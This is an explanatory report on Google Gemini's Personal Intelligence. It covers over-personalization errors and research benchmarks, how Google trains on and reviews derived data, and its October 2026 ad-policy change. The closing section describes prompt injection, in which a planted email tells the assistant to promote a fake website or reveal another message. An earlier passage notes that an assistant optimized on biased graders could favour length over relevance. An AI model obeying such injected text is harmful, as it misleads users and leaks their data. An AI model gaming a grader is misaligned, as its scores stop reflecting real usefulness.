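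Users can run a small version of the ATM-Bench comparison themselves. If Gemini gets a flight detail wrong, they can start a new chat with Personal Intelligence turned off, paste in the correct confirmation email and ask again. A correct answer would suggest that the original search missed the email or that other emails led to the wrong answer. If Gemini still gets it wrong, better retrieval would not have helped.

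## When Gemini draws the wrong conclusion or personalizes too much

Over-personalization means using a personal detail that isn't relevant to the question, or giving it too much weight. It differs from a false belief about the user because the detail may be true. Make Tech Easier's *Why I Stopped Personalizing AI Chatbots* describes asking Gemini about text messaging on an Android phone with two SIM cards. Gemini had correct information that the writer uses Linux on a computer, but it gave instructions for using the Android app on Linux instead of on the phone.

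Users can correct Gemini if it wrongly concludes that they play golf, but if it personalizes too much around a marathon they really are running, there is no factual error for them to correct.

### Google's list of known problems

Google published a list of known problems when it launched Personal Intelligence in January 2026. The problems and examples in the table come from Venkatachary, but the causes are partly inference.

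| Problem | Google's example | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Over-personalization | A trip to Australia planned around coffee shops | A true detail gets too much weight |
| Another person's tastes | Heavy metal concerts suggested to someone who bought tickets for their brother | The receipt names the buyer, not the fan |
| Incomplete information | A summary of last month with only some of its activities | The search misses items, or no app recorded them |
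| Mixed-up timelines | An application deadline described as past when it is still ahead | Gemini misreads a date or compares it wrongly |
| Misread relationships | A mother mistaken for a grandmother | The emails are ambiguous |
| Missed life changes | An anniversary dinner suggested after a divorce | Old records outnumber new ones |
| Incorrect assumptions | A sequel recommended to someone who returned the first book | Gemini misses the later record |
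| Overlooked corrections | A steakhouse suggested a week after the user said they don't usually eat steak | Gemini misses the correction or gives it too little weight |

Only the first row is over-personalization in the strict sense. Venkatachary calls it "tunnel vision" and gives two more examples. In one, the marathon runner asks about socks. In the other, a user's inbox has an email about their job, and Gemini starts tying its answers to their work as a software engineer. In the Australia example, a liking for coffee shops justifies including one in Melbourne, but not building the whole itinerary around them.

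The returned book and the divorce can both mislead Gemini because a genuine record has gone out of date. The mistake about the book should be easier to fix. Shops usually confirm returns by email, so Gemini could check for later messages about the same order before treating a purchase as final. With a divorce, there may be no email announcing it, while years of photos with the former partner stay in the library.

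Research on changing preferences suggests this is a general weakness. *PERMA* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten users whose preferences emerged over more than 800 events. Memory systems that linked related conversations identified preferences more precisely than an ordinary search of the raw text, but they still struggled to keep a consistent picture of each user over time and across subjects. Most of these preferences developed gradually, so the benchmark is only indirect evidence about sudden changes like a divorce.

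Gemini may find the right email and still misread a date or relationship in it. For example, a woman writing to her grown son might sign off as "Grandma" because his children will see the message too, and Gemini might take her for his grandmother. A deadline of "15 January" could be past or upcoming if the email doesn't include the year.

### The golf photos

Woodward describes a parent with hundreds of photos taken at a golf course. Gemini might conclude that the parent loves golf, when in fact they don't like it and are there for their son.

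The photos leave little doubt that the parent spends a lot of time at the golf course. But a keen golfer and a devoted parent could both have hundreds of golf photos, so another hundred wouldn't help Gemini tell them apart.

Gemini would need evidence that distinguishes a parent who plays golf from one who only watches their son play. Receipts for junior lessons and tournament entries in the son's name would suggest that he is the player, while regular bookings for one adult would suggest that the parent plays too. Photo dates could also help. If the golf photos stop whenever the son is away at camp, the parent probably isn't going without him.

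Even together, this evidence couldn't establish how the parent feels, since someone who started going for their son's sake may have come to enjoy golf. The parent's own statement would answer the question, so Gemini should give "I don't like golf" more weight than any number of photos.

Whether Gemini should ask if the parent plays golf depends on the request. If the parent wants ideas for the weekend, Gemini can include golf among several suggestions or leave it out, and a wrong guess wastes a few seconds of reading. If the parent wants a week's vacation planned, choosing a golf resort would determine the location and much of the cost, so Gemini should ask first.

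### The marathon runner's socks

In the socks example, Gemini's data correctly shows that the user has a marathon coming up, but not whether this question is related to it.

In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways an assistant can treat a remembered preference: ignore it, use it to support a general answer, or let it dominate the answer. An assistant that recommends only running socks because it remembers a user's marathon lets that memory dominate. Feng and colleagues call this a "filter bubble" error when general suggestions would also have been appropriate.

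Their remedy is to work backward from the wording of the question to what the user probably wants:

P(intent | question, memory) ∝ P(question | intent, memory) × P(intent | memory)

The last term is how likely the user is to want a particular thing, given what the assistant has stored about them. The term before it is how likely they are to phrase the question this way if they want that thing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of this runner's questions about socks concern running. When they want running socks, they leave out the word "running" 30% of the time. When they want everyday socks, they ask the plain question 80% of the time. The chance that "What kind of socks should I buy?" is about running is then:

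(0.5 × 0.3) ÷ (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.15 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 27%

The plain wording has lowered the chance from 50% to 27%, because a runner who wanted running socks would probably have mentioned running.

Other evidence could change this estimate. Running becomes much more likely if the user complained about blisters earlier in the chat, and less likely if they spent the morning searching for dress shoes.

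Gemini can recommend everyday socks here and add a sentence about socks for the marathon, so it doesn't need to ask. Asking would make sense if the user wanted Gemini to pick a single pair, since a good running sock may look odd with a suit.

### When asking is the wrong choice

Clarifying questions can also hurt. In the divorce example, asking whether the user is still married could be more painful than a generic dinner suggestion. Gemini could instead ask if the dinner is for a special occasion, which doesn't reveal what it has assumed.

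For *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed 14 people who use AI companions and other virtual characters to study how AI should use its memories of users. In their procedure, the model chooses whether to ignore a memory, use it silently, mention it or ask first. One participant wanted to be asked before every use, but Guo and colleagues point out that constant requests for permission would interrupt the conversation. Another had asked for something iced to cool down, and the companion reminded them not to have anything cold. A current request should normally override a stored preference without the model having to ask.

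In a test of five models on 80 scenarios, two AI judges preferred answers written with this procedure, by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points. The advantage was not clear for the GPT and Claude models, and no humans judged the answers.

### Retrieving memories when none is relevant

The systems in the next three studies remember conversations or stated preferences. Like the earlier benchmarks, these studies don't test Google's retrieval engine.

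Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, released the most detailed test of over-personalization in January. It has 1,700 questions based on long conversations involving 20 speakers. AI models wrote the questions and people reviewed them. They cover three problems:

- Irrelevance (418 questions): the answer brings in personal details that the question doesn't call for.
- Repetition (882 questions): the assistant gives similar answers to different questions because it keeps reusing the same memories.
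- Sycophancy (400 questions): the assistant agrees with a false or extreme statement because it seems to fit the user.

Some of the irrelevance questions have nothing to do with the user's interests, such as when someone who loves cooking asks about the difference between HTTP and HTTPS. Others only seem related to those interests. For example, when a software engineer asks for fun things to do with a visiting six-year-old nephew, the assistant may suggest coding.

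Hu and colleagues tested six models, each without memory and with four memory systems. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A higher score means less over-personalization.

| Memory system | Unrelated questions | Questions that only look related | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6 | 95.2 | 70.6 |
| Simple search of past conversations | 69.0 | 40.2 | 52.1 |
| Mem0 | 32.5 | 28.8 | 37.1 |
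| MemOS | 30.5 | 23.2 | 33.9 |
| MemU | 25.7 | 22.4 | 33.1 |

Adding memory lowered the overall score in every combination, by 26.2% to 61.1%. Simple search generally lowered it the least. Systems that summarize memories or build a profile of the user did worse, and Google's may have a similar problem because its context packing also condenses personal data.

Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to two causes. First, memory systems retrieve something even when nothing is relevant. A search that returns the five closest matches returns five items for the HTTP question too, however distant they are. Second, models give the retrieved memories too much attention, more than twice as much per token as they give the user's question. This fits the errors well, but it doesn't prove that the attention causes them.

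A minimum similarity score could keep references to cooking out of the HTTP answer. It would do little for the nephew question, because the memories retrieved for such questions closely resemble them. The model has to recognize that a memory on a similar subject can still be useless.

The benchmark's scores don't measure how often people encounter over-personalization, because reviewers kept a question only if they found the answer with memory inappropriate compared with the one without. They kept about 40% of the 4,289 filtered questions. The benchmark also tests only single text questions in English, with no photos.

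Feng and colleagues compared models with people on a simpler task, deciding how a given preference applies to a question. When the preference should have been ignored, people ignored it 86% of the time. The four models did so between 6% and 38% of the time, even though their prompt told them to judge whether each memory applied. The scores only partly support the paper's conclusion that more capable models do worse at this. GPT-5 scored 12% and GPT-4.1 scored 28%, but the smallest model scored lowest. All four models date from 2025 or earlier.

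### Do people prefer the personalized answer?

An answer can use a relevant memory correctly and still be worse for the person who asked. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) reports an experiment in which 87 people compared answers to their own questions. Each participant had ChatGPT build a profile from their past chats and list their recent questions, then added events from the past month. For each question, the researchers retrieved nine memories and had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 write one answer with them and one without. Participants saw the two answers side by side, unlabeled.

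The researchers also varied how strongly they told the model to use the memories.

| Instruction | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only when memories would meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The results come from 821 judgments split across the three instructions, so gaps of about three points could easily be due to chance. The larger gap in the last row is better evidence that pushing a model to personalize makes its answers less welcome.

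Gemini did worst under the middle instruction. Participants preferred its answer without memory 59.5% of the time and its answer with memory 30.7% of the time. For GPT and Claude, they preferred the answer with memory more often than the one without. Google put Gemini 3.1 Pro in the Gemini app in February, but the app uses different data, searches it differently and presumably has different instructions.

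Two of the published examples show how much the value of memory depends on the question. One participant asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting or over several evenings. The model without memory asked what "them" meant, while the model with memory found a note about a Spider-Man trilogy and suggested one film a night. The participant slightly preferred the second answer. Another participant asked when to work on a presentation due the next day. The answer with memory scheduled the main work around noon, when this person is most productive. That seems sensible, but the participant strongly preferred the answer without memory, which was longer and had a more detailed plan.

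Each participant saw only the 15 pairs of answers, out of about 100, in which memory had made the most difference. The percentages therefore don't apply to everyday questions, many of which would get nearly the same answer with or without memory. Participants' preferences were also unstable. When ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later, they favored the same answer 68% of the time.

Automatic graders chose answers with memory much more often than participants did. For the 291 pairs with a strong preference, participants chose the answer with memory 45.0% of the time, compared with 67.2% for GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, and 81.1% for Skywork, a model trained to score answers. When the researchers hid the memories from Skywork, its figure fell to 19.6%, so seeing the memories apparently led it to give higher scores to answers that used them.

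Developers often use automatic graders to train and test models, so a company that relied on graders like these could make its assistant more intrusive while its scores improved. Google hasn't disclosed how it grades personalized answers. The finding also weakens the evidence for Guo and colleagues' procedure, because only AI judges have assessed it.

### Correcting Gemini

Google first suggests telling Gemini what it got wrong. This suits wrong conclusions, such as the one about golf. Google admits that Gemini sometimes overlooks corrections, more often when the prompt is ambiguous, but gives no rate. This is the only published evidence on how well correcting Gemini works.

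A correction may fail because Gemini has to find it again. If the correction is only in an old chat, a later search for weekend ideas could return dozens of golf photos and miss it. Saving it in Gemini's standing instructions is probably more reliable, though Google hasn't published a comparison.

When Gemini personalizes too much, the user needs to correct when it uses a fact rather than the fact itself. The runner could write, "Don't consider my marathon unless I ask about running." It is unknown how reliably Gemini follows such a rule in later chats.

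### Answering without personal data

Regenerating an answer without personalization should, almost by definition, keep out irrelevant personal details, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's score of 99.6 on unrelated questions without memory supports this. But it doesn't correct a false conclusion about the user, which can return in the next chat. It also removes useful details, so a restaurant list would no longer take the user's hotel into account, even though it would also drop an unwanted theme.

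Some people may prefer to leave personalization off. When a Tom's Guide reviewer asked for a chicken recipe, Gemini brought up an upcoming book fair (*I turned off Gemini Personal Intelligence for a week*). The reviewer said similar intrusions happened nearly every time and found the answers more focused with the feature off. This is one person's impression, but the reviewer also had a work account without the feature for comparison.

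### Making the model more selective

Developers can also tell a model to use memories more sparingly. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes strict instructions to ignore all memories except those needed to answer correctly. These would probably prevent the coffee-shop itinerary, but they would also rule out much of what Google advertises, such as considering a family's road trips when someone asks about tires. In the 87-person experiment, the share of people who preferred the answer with memory was less than five percentage points higher under the most cautious instruction than under the middle one.

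Hu and colleagues tried five ways of filtering or condensing memories before the model answers. The more effective ones improved OP-Bench scores by up to 20%, but often made the assistant worse at recalling facts about the user, by up to 8.5%. The others did little harm to recall but improved the scores by at most 6.7%. None brought the scores close to those of an assistant without memory.

Feng and colleagues' method of reasoning about the user's intent looks more promising. It fixed about 80% of the bad answers they had collected from a large commercial assistant. That result alone doesn't show whether the method makes good answers worse, but the method also improved accuracy by about 35% on their benchmark, which includes questions where the model should use the memory.

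Another approach is to train on what users prefer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* takes a first step with a model that predicts which of two answers a person will choose. It compares the answers on 12 features and adds up the results:

P(prefers the answer with memory) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₂x₁₂

Each x is the value of one feature, such as the difference in the number of headings, and training sets the weights, w, and the constant, b. The model predicted 72.8% of strong preferences correctly, compared with 58.1% for GPT-5.2 as a judge. The model probably can't improve much, since people repeated their own strong choices only 73.9% of the time.

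An assistant trained to maximize this model's score might learn to write longer answers with more headings before it learned to leave out the marathon, because the model gives length and headings more weight than the relevance of the memories. An increase of one standard deviation in relevance multiplies the odds of preferring the answer with memory by e^0.386, or about 1.5, while the same increase in headings multiplies them by e^0.646, or about 1.9. The researchers haven't yet used the model to train an assistant. For answers written by Gemini, the model was right 75.0% of the time, only slightly better than the 70.6% from always guessing that the person preferred the answer without memory.

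### Google's progress since January

Google said in January that it was working on the listed problems through internal testing and model tuning, and it asked users to give bad answers a thumbs down. Google's *Release Notes* (2026) for the Gemini app, up to 29 July, announce several new models but no improvement on any of these problems. The new models and Gemini 4 may make fewer of these mistakes, but Google doesn't appear to have published any measure of progress since January.

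In July, Woodward asked people on X what Gemini should have been able to do well long ago. He received more than 1,700 replies, according to Android Authority's *Google asked what Gemini still gets wrong, and users didn't hold back* (2026). The most common complaint was unreliable Workspace connections, followed by unreliable tool calls. Woodward agreed with both complaints and promised "noticeable gains soon" on tool calls. More reliable tool calls could mean fewer missing items, but they wouldn't stop Gemini from using a detail that doesn't belong.

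None of the requests Android Authority reported were about over-personalization. It may bother fewer people than a failed search does, or the people it bothers may have turned the feature off.

Google has given Personal Intelligence more chances to act without being asked. Daily Brief, which began rolling out to US subscribers in May, picks out priorities from a user's email, calendar and chats and suggests next steps. If Gemini wrongly infers that a graduate school deadline has passed, it might leave the application out of the brief, and the user would see no mistake to correct.

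## What happens to the summaries and inferences: training, human review and advertising

To answer a personal question, Gemini usually turns the emails and photos it finds into new text. Suppose Ana asks what to do on her next trip, and Gemini finds this message in Gmail: "We look forward to welcoming you and Rui to our six-room guesthouse in Évora for three nights from 14 May." Gemini might summarize it as "guesthouse in Évora, 14–17 May, two people". If her mailbox has several bookings like this one, Gemini might also infer that she likes small hotels.

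The summary, the inference and any excerpt that Gemini copies from the message are derived data. Google's best-known privacy promises about Personal Intelligence concern the original Gmail inbox and Photos library. The rules for derived data are looser. Google can train models on it and show it to human reviewers, and Search services can use it for ads.

### What Google trains on

Venkatachary writes that the Gemini app doesn't train directly on a user's Gmail inbox or Photos library, but that Google does train on prompts, responses, and the summaries, excerpts and inferences that help answer the prompts. When Google opened the feature to free users in March, it mentioned only "limited info" such as prompts and the model's responses. Even that would include personal details, because a useful answer to Ana has to mention Évora.

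The statement rules out copying a whole mailbox into the training data, but it doesn't rule out training on the contents of individual emails. If Gemini never uses a 2019 email from Ana's doctor to answer a question, that email stays out of training, at least by this route.

How much information from her emails gets into the training data depends partly on how often she uses the feature. If she asked three personal questions a day and each answer drew on five emails, Gemini would use emails about 5,500 times a year. If those emails were all different, they would make up more than a quarter of a 20,000-email mailbox. But many would be the same few bookings and receipts, and Google hasn't disclosed what share of interactions it trains on, so the true figure could be far lower.

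Google warns on its help page for Search services that when an email is brief or particularly relevant to the question, "the summary may just be the email or file". Ana's confirmation is one sentence long, so there is little to condense. Google could train on its full text and still truthfully say that it doesn't train directly on her inbox, because the text came from an interaction with Search. The warning still applied on 1 November, according to *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* (2026), a report by the Taiwan-based community anoni.net. The warning covers Search services, but the same could easily happen in the Gemini app, since an excerpt from a one-sentence email may well be the whole email.

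Google also asks people not to connect apps that contain personal or confidential information they wouldn't want it to use for training. Nearly every mailbox contains such information, so anyone who followed this advice strictly wouldn't connect Gmail.

Language models sometimes memorize and reproduce passages from their training data, especially passages that occur many times. A model is unlikely to reproduce a single hotel confirmation word for word. But if Google has already trained a model on Ana's confirmation email, deleting the email won't undo the training.

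### Opting out of training

In the Gemini app, Google can use saved activity to train its models when the Keep Activity setting is on. When it is off, Google doesn't train on future chats unless the user sends feedback, but Personal Intelligence doesn't work. Ana therefore can't use Personal Intelligence in her ordinary chats without allowing the training. She can use temporary chats, which Google doesn't train on, for one-off questions, but they don't suit an assistant that is supposed to remember her.

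Google also says the Gemini settings don't control its processing of chats to create anonymized data, which it uses to improve its services.

Search services offer even less choice. Google's help page includes a question from a user who doesn't want Google to train on data from connected apps. Google answers that people can use AI Mode without connecting the apps and can delete their saved history. It doesn't offer a setting that turns off training while the apps stay connected.

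### How Google protects the data

Google's first reply to privacy concerns is that the feature is optional. Google also pointed out at launch that the data is already on its servers, so users don't have to send it to another company to get a personalized assistant. That is an advantage over uploading years of email to a start-up, but it doesn't limit what Google does with the data.

Also, only the account holder gets to make this choice. Rui and the guesthouse owner appear in Ana's email, and neither opted in. Google acknowledges that it processes other people's personal data when someone asks for a summary of an email from a named contact.

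A second protection is filtering. For Search services, Google takes steps to "reduce personal information" in personalized interactions before training on them, except when it is dealing with abuse or harm. This is a weaker commitment than removing all of it. A filter might delete Ana's name but leave the six rooms, the town and the dates, which would be enough for the owner to recognize the booking. Google doesn't explain on the help page what the filter looks for or how often it misses something.

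Differential privacy would be a stronger protection. It adds measured random noise during training so that the finished model would be almost the same without any one person's data. Google doesn't mention differential privacy on the Search help page or in the Gemini Apps Privacy Notice, so users have no reason to assume it protects their summaries.

### Human review

Reviewers, some of whom work for outside service providers, see a sample of Gemini chats and of the data that AI Mode processes. They judge whether answers were inaccurate, harmful or poor, and suggest better ones. For AI Mode, they may see the prompt and the answer, along with the summaries, excerpts and inferences used to produce it.

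There is a good case for including the derived data in human review, because a reviewer can't tell whether Gemini was right about Évora without some record of the booking. People may also be better at spotting too much personalization than automatic graders, which favored answers that used memory in the 87-person experiment.

Google disconnects the data from the user's account before service providers see it, and for Search it also reduces the personal information. It doesn't make the same promises for reviewers on its own staff. A chat disconnected from the account still isn't anonymous if it names the people involved.

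Once Google has disconnected a reviewed chat from Ana's account, deleting her activity no longer deletes the reviewed copy. Google keeps these copies for up to three years.

Reviewers of AI Mode don't look at pictures from a user's Google Photos library unless there is a case of abuse or harm or the user sends feedback. They can see summaries, inferences and generated images based on the library. This gives some pictures only modest protection, because a summary such as "child in a hospital bed" reveals the important part without the photo.

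A thumbs down on a Gemini answer can send Google the conversation and personal content from Connected Apps. Specially trained teams review this material, and Google keeps it for up to three years. Someone who objects to an answer because it used a medical email may unintentionally send part of that email to a reviewer.

### The October change to Google's ad rules

Google's *Privacy Policy* used to rule out personalized ads based on content from Drive, Gmail or Photos. The version that took effect on 16 October 2026 keeps this sentence but adds an exception for people who choose to share that content with another Google service that shows personalized ads. *Blink and you missed it* (Ghedin, 2026) quotes the old and new wording.

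*The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* describes two further edits. Google added that users may let Search or the Gemini app access their Photos, Gmail and Drive data, and that Search may process some of it to personalize content, including ads. It also added "personalized content from Google services" to its description of what ads draw on, which previously covered a person's interests and activity.

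Google illustrates the new text with a person who asks Search about a recent hotel booking and gets suggestions for things to do nearby. Ana's question about her trip is similar. If she hasn't connected Gmail, the words "my next trip" give an ad system little information for choosing an ad. If she has, the answer discusses Évora in May, and the system could use that answer to choose an ad for a walking tour there without going back to the email.

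This helps to reconcile two statements Google has made about ads. In a statement that Ars Technica published on 23 October, Google said that connecting apps is opt-in and that ads would continue to be relevant to the query, the context of the response and the user's interests, but would not be based directly on the Gmail inbox or Photos library. On its Search help page, however, Google says it may also use the derived data behind personalized answers to show ads. As with training, the word "directly" matters, because an ad can still depend on what one of Ana's emails said even though Google doesn't go through her inbox to choose it.

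Google doesn't give advertisers access to a user's inbox or photos, and it doesn't show personalized ads based on sensitive categories such as health, race, religion or sexual orientation. A preference for small hotels isn't in any of these categories, and many hotels would pay to advertise to someone who has it.

It is unclear whether Google can use such an inference to choose ads for later, unrelated searches. Many people might accept the walking-tour ad, since it would appear beside an answer about the same trip. Fewer might accept an ad for a small hotel beside an unrelated search three months later. Google's reference to the user's interests could cover the hotel ad, and so could its warning to users who disconnect the apps. According to Shah (2026), in *Don't want Google using your Gmail or Photos info for ads?*, Google tells them that it can still use the data it has already collected,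 including for ads.

The number of people who have seen ads of this kind is also unknown. In March, Google planned to keep AI Mode free of ads for the time being for people who had connected their apps. TechSpot's *Google's privacy policy now has a loophole* (2026) reports that Google had started testing ads for them by late October. The new policy permits these ads but doesn't show how often they appear.

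### Objections to the change

Critics mostly accept Google's claim that it isn't scanning every inbox for ads, but they object that permission for one use has become permission for another. Sood (2026), in *Google makes a privacy policy exception*, notes that a person may be happy for Google to use a hotel booking to answer a question but not to decide which ads might interest them. Ghedin calls the new wording vague, probably on purpose, and argues that Google pushes its AI features so hard that people could easily share something without noticing.

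The timing weakens the opt-in defense. Someone who connected Gmail to AI Mode in January did so under a policy that had no exception for ads, but The Verge reported that people who had already connected their apps may now see ads based on their email and photos. Shah doubts that most people would have agreed to the ad clause if Google had asked them.

Google had given some notice, though not where many users would look. In May, it still promised without qualification in *Ads that respect your privacy* that it didn't use data from Drive, Gmail or Photos for ads. By June, however, Google had included an exception on its help page for Gemini features in Photos, giving Personal Intelligence in Search as an example of a connection that could make Photos data available for ads. Fast Company Middle East had also noticed before October that Google's public statements didn't rule out ads based on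 Gmail data.

Feelings are strong partly because Google used to scan free Gmail accounts to target ads, and stopped in 2017 after lawsuits and years of criticism. According to TechSpot, the October wording appears to be the first since then to let inbox content influence ads, even indirectly.

People who want personalized answers without personalized ads can turn off ad personalization in My Ad Center, Google's page of ad controls. Doing so doesn't necessarily stop connected apps from supplying data to the AI features. People have less choice over training.

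The anoni.net community found no public response from regulators or advocacy groups as of 1 November. *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* lists some rules that might apply, but doesn't determine whether they do. In Taiwan, where people can connect Gmail to Search, a company that uses personal data for marketing has to stop once the person objects. South Korea's privacy regulator set out a plan in 2024 to let advertisers use online behavioral data without consent if it doesn't identify anyone. Neither deals specifically with ads based on a connected mailbox. A summary such as "guesthouse in Évora, two people" would be hard to classify under the Korean plan, because whether it identifies Ana depends on what else is stored with it.

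### Ads and the Gemini app

The rules are different in the Gemini app. Google states in the app's privacy hub, last updated in August, that it doesn't use Gemini chats to show ads and will clearly tell users if this changes. The October policy names only Search as a service that may process the connected data for ads, and Shah reported in November that Gemini data wasn't used for ads. Ghedin's warning that anything shared with Gemini becomes available for ads therefore goes further than Google's published rules.

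The promise covers chats, but when Gemini passes information from a chat to another Google service, the main privacy policy applies to it there. For example, if Gemini recommends a suitcase for the trip and Ana adds it to her Google shopping cart, Google saves the cart data to her Google Wallet and, depending on her settings, can use it for ads.

The Gemini app and AI Mode may soon be harder to tell apart. In November, Google announced that AI Mode would be able to connect to the Gemini app. AI Mode supports personalized ads, so Google will need to explain whether its promise still covers Gemini chats once AI Mode can use them.

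### Why disconnecting an app doesn't erase the details

When Gemini uses an email to suggest what Ana could do in Évora, the answer is saved in a chat, separate from that email. Disconnecting Gmail stops Gemini from fetching more emails but leaves the chat unchanged. If she later asks for ideas for a weekend away, Gemini may still find Évora in that chat and mention it.

Search services work similarly but keep their own record, called Search Services History. They also connect to Gmail separately, so disconnecting Gmail from Search services doesn't disconnect it from the Gemini app. The table shows what each step does for the hotel booking.

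| What Ana does | What it stops | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the email | New answers based on the original, though perhaps not for days | Details in Gemini chats and in Search Services History |
| Disconnects Gmail from the Gemini app | New searches of her mail by the app | Past chats, and the separate connection to Search |
| Disconnects Google Workspace from Search services | New use of her mail in AI Mode | Search Services History, which Google can still use for training and ads |
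| Deletes the Gemini chat | Use of that chat to personalize later answers | Copies that service providers have already reviewed |
| Deletes her Search Services History | Further use of the details saved there | Gemini chats |

Ana would have to do all five to remove the booking as completely as she can. By default, Google deletes Gemini activity after 18 months, but she can change this to 3 or 36 months or turn automatic deletion off. A shorter period is probably the most practical choice for someone who uses the feature often, since finding every chat that mentions one trip could take a long time.

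Gemini Spark is a beta feature that carries out tasks for the user, partly on a remote computer. The files it saves there can include sensitive details from Personal Intelligence, and deleting Gemini activity doesn't remove them. Google provides a separate control for these files in the Spark settings.

### Instructions hidden in an email

Anyone can send Ana an email, and Gemini may read it while answering her. An attacker could write one that tells the assistant to recommend a fake website or reveal something from another message, perhaps in text she wouldn't notice. This is called prompt injection. It can work because a language model receives the user's request and the text of the email in the same context, and may treat instructions in the email as if they came from the user. The danger grows when the assistant can also send messages or buy things. Venkatachary gives the subject half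 a sentence in Google's January paper, saying that Google has worked to "increase resistance to prompt injections". He doesn't describe the defenses or give test results, and greater resistance doesn't guarantee that an attack will fail.
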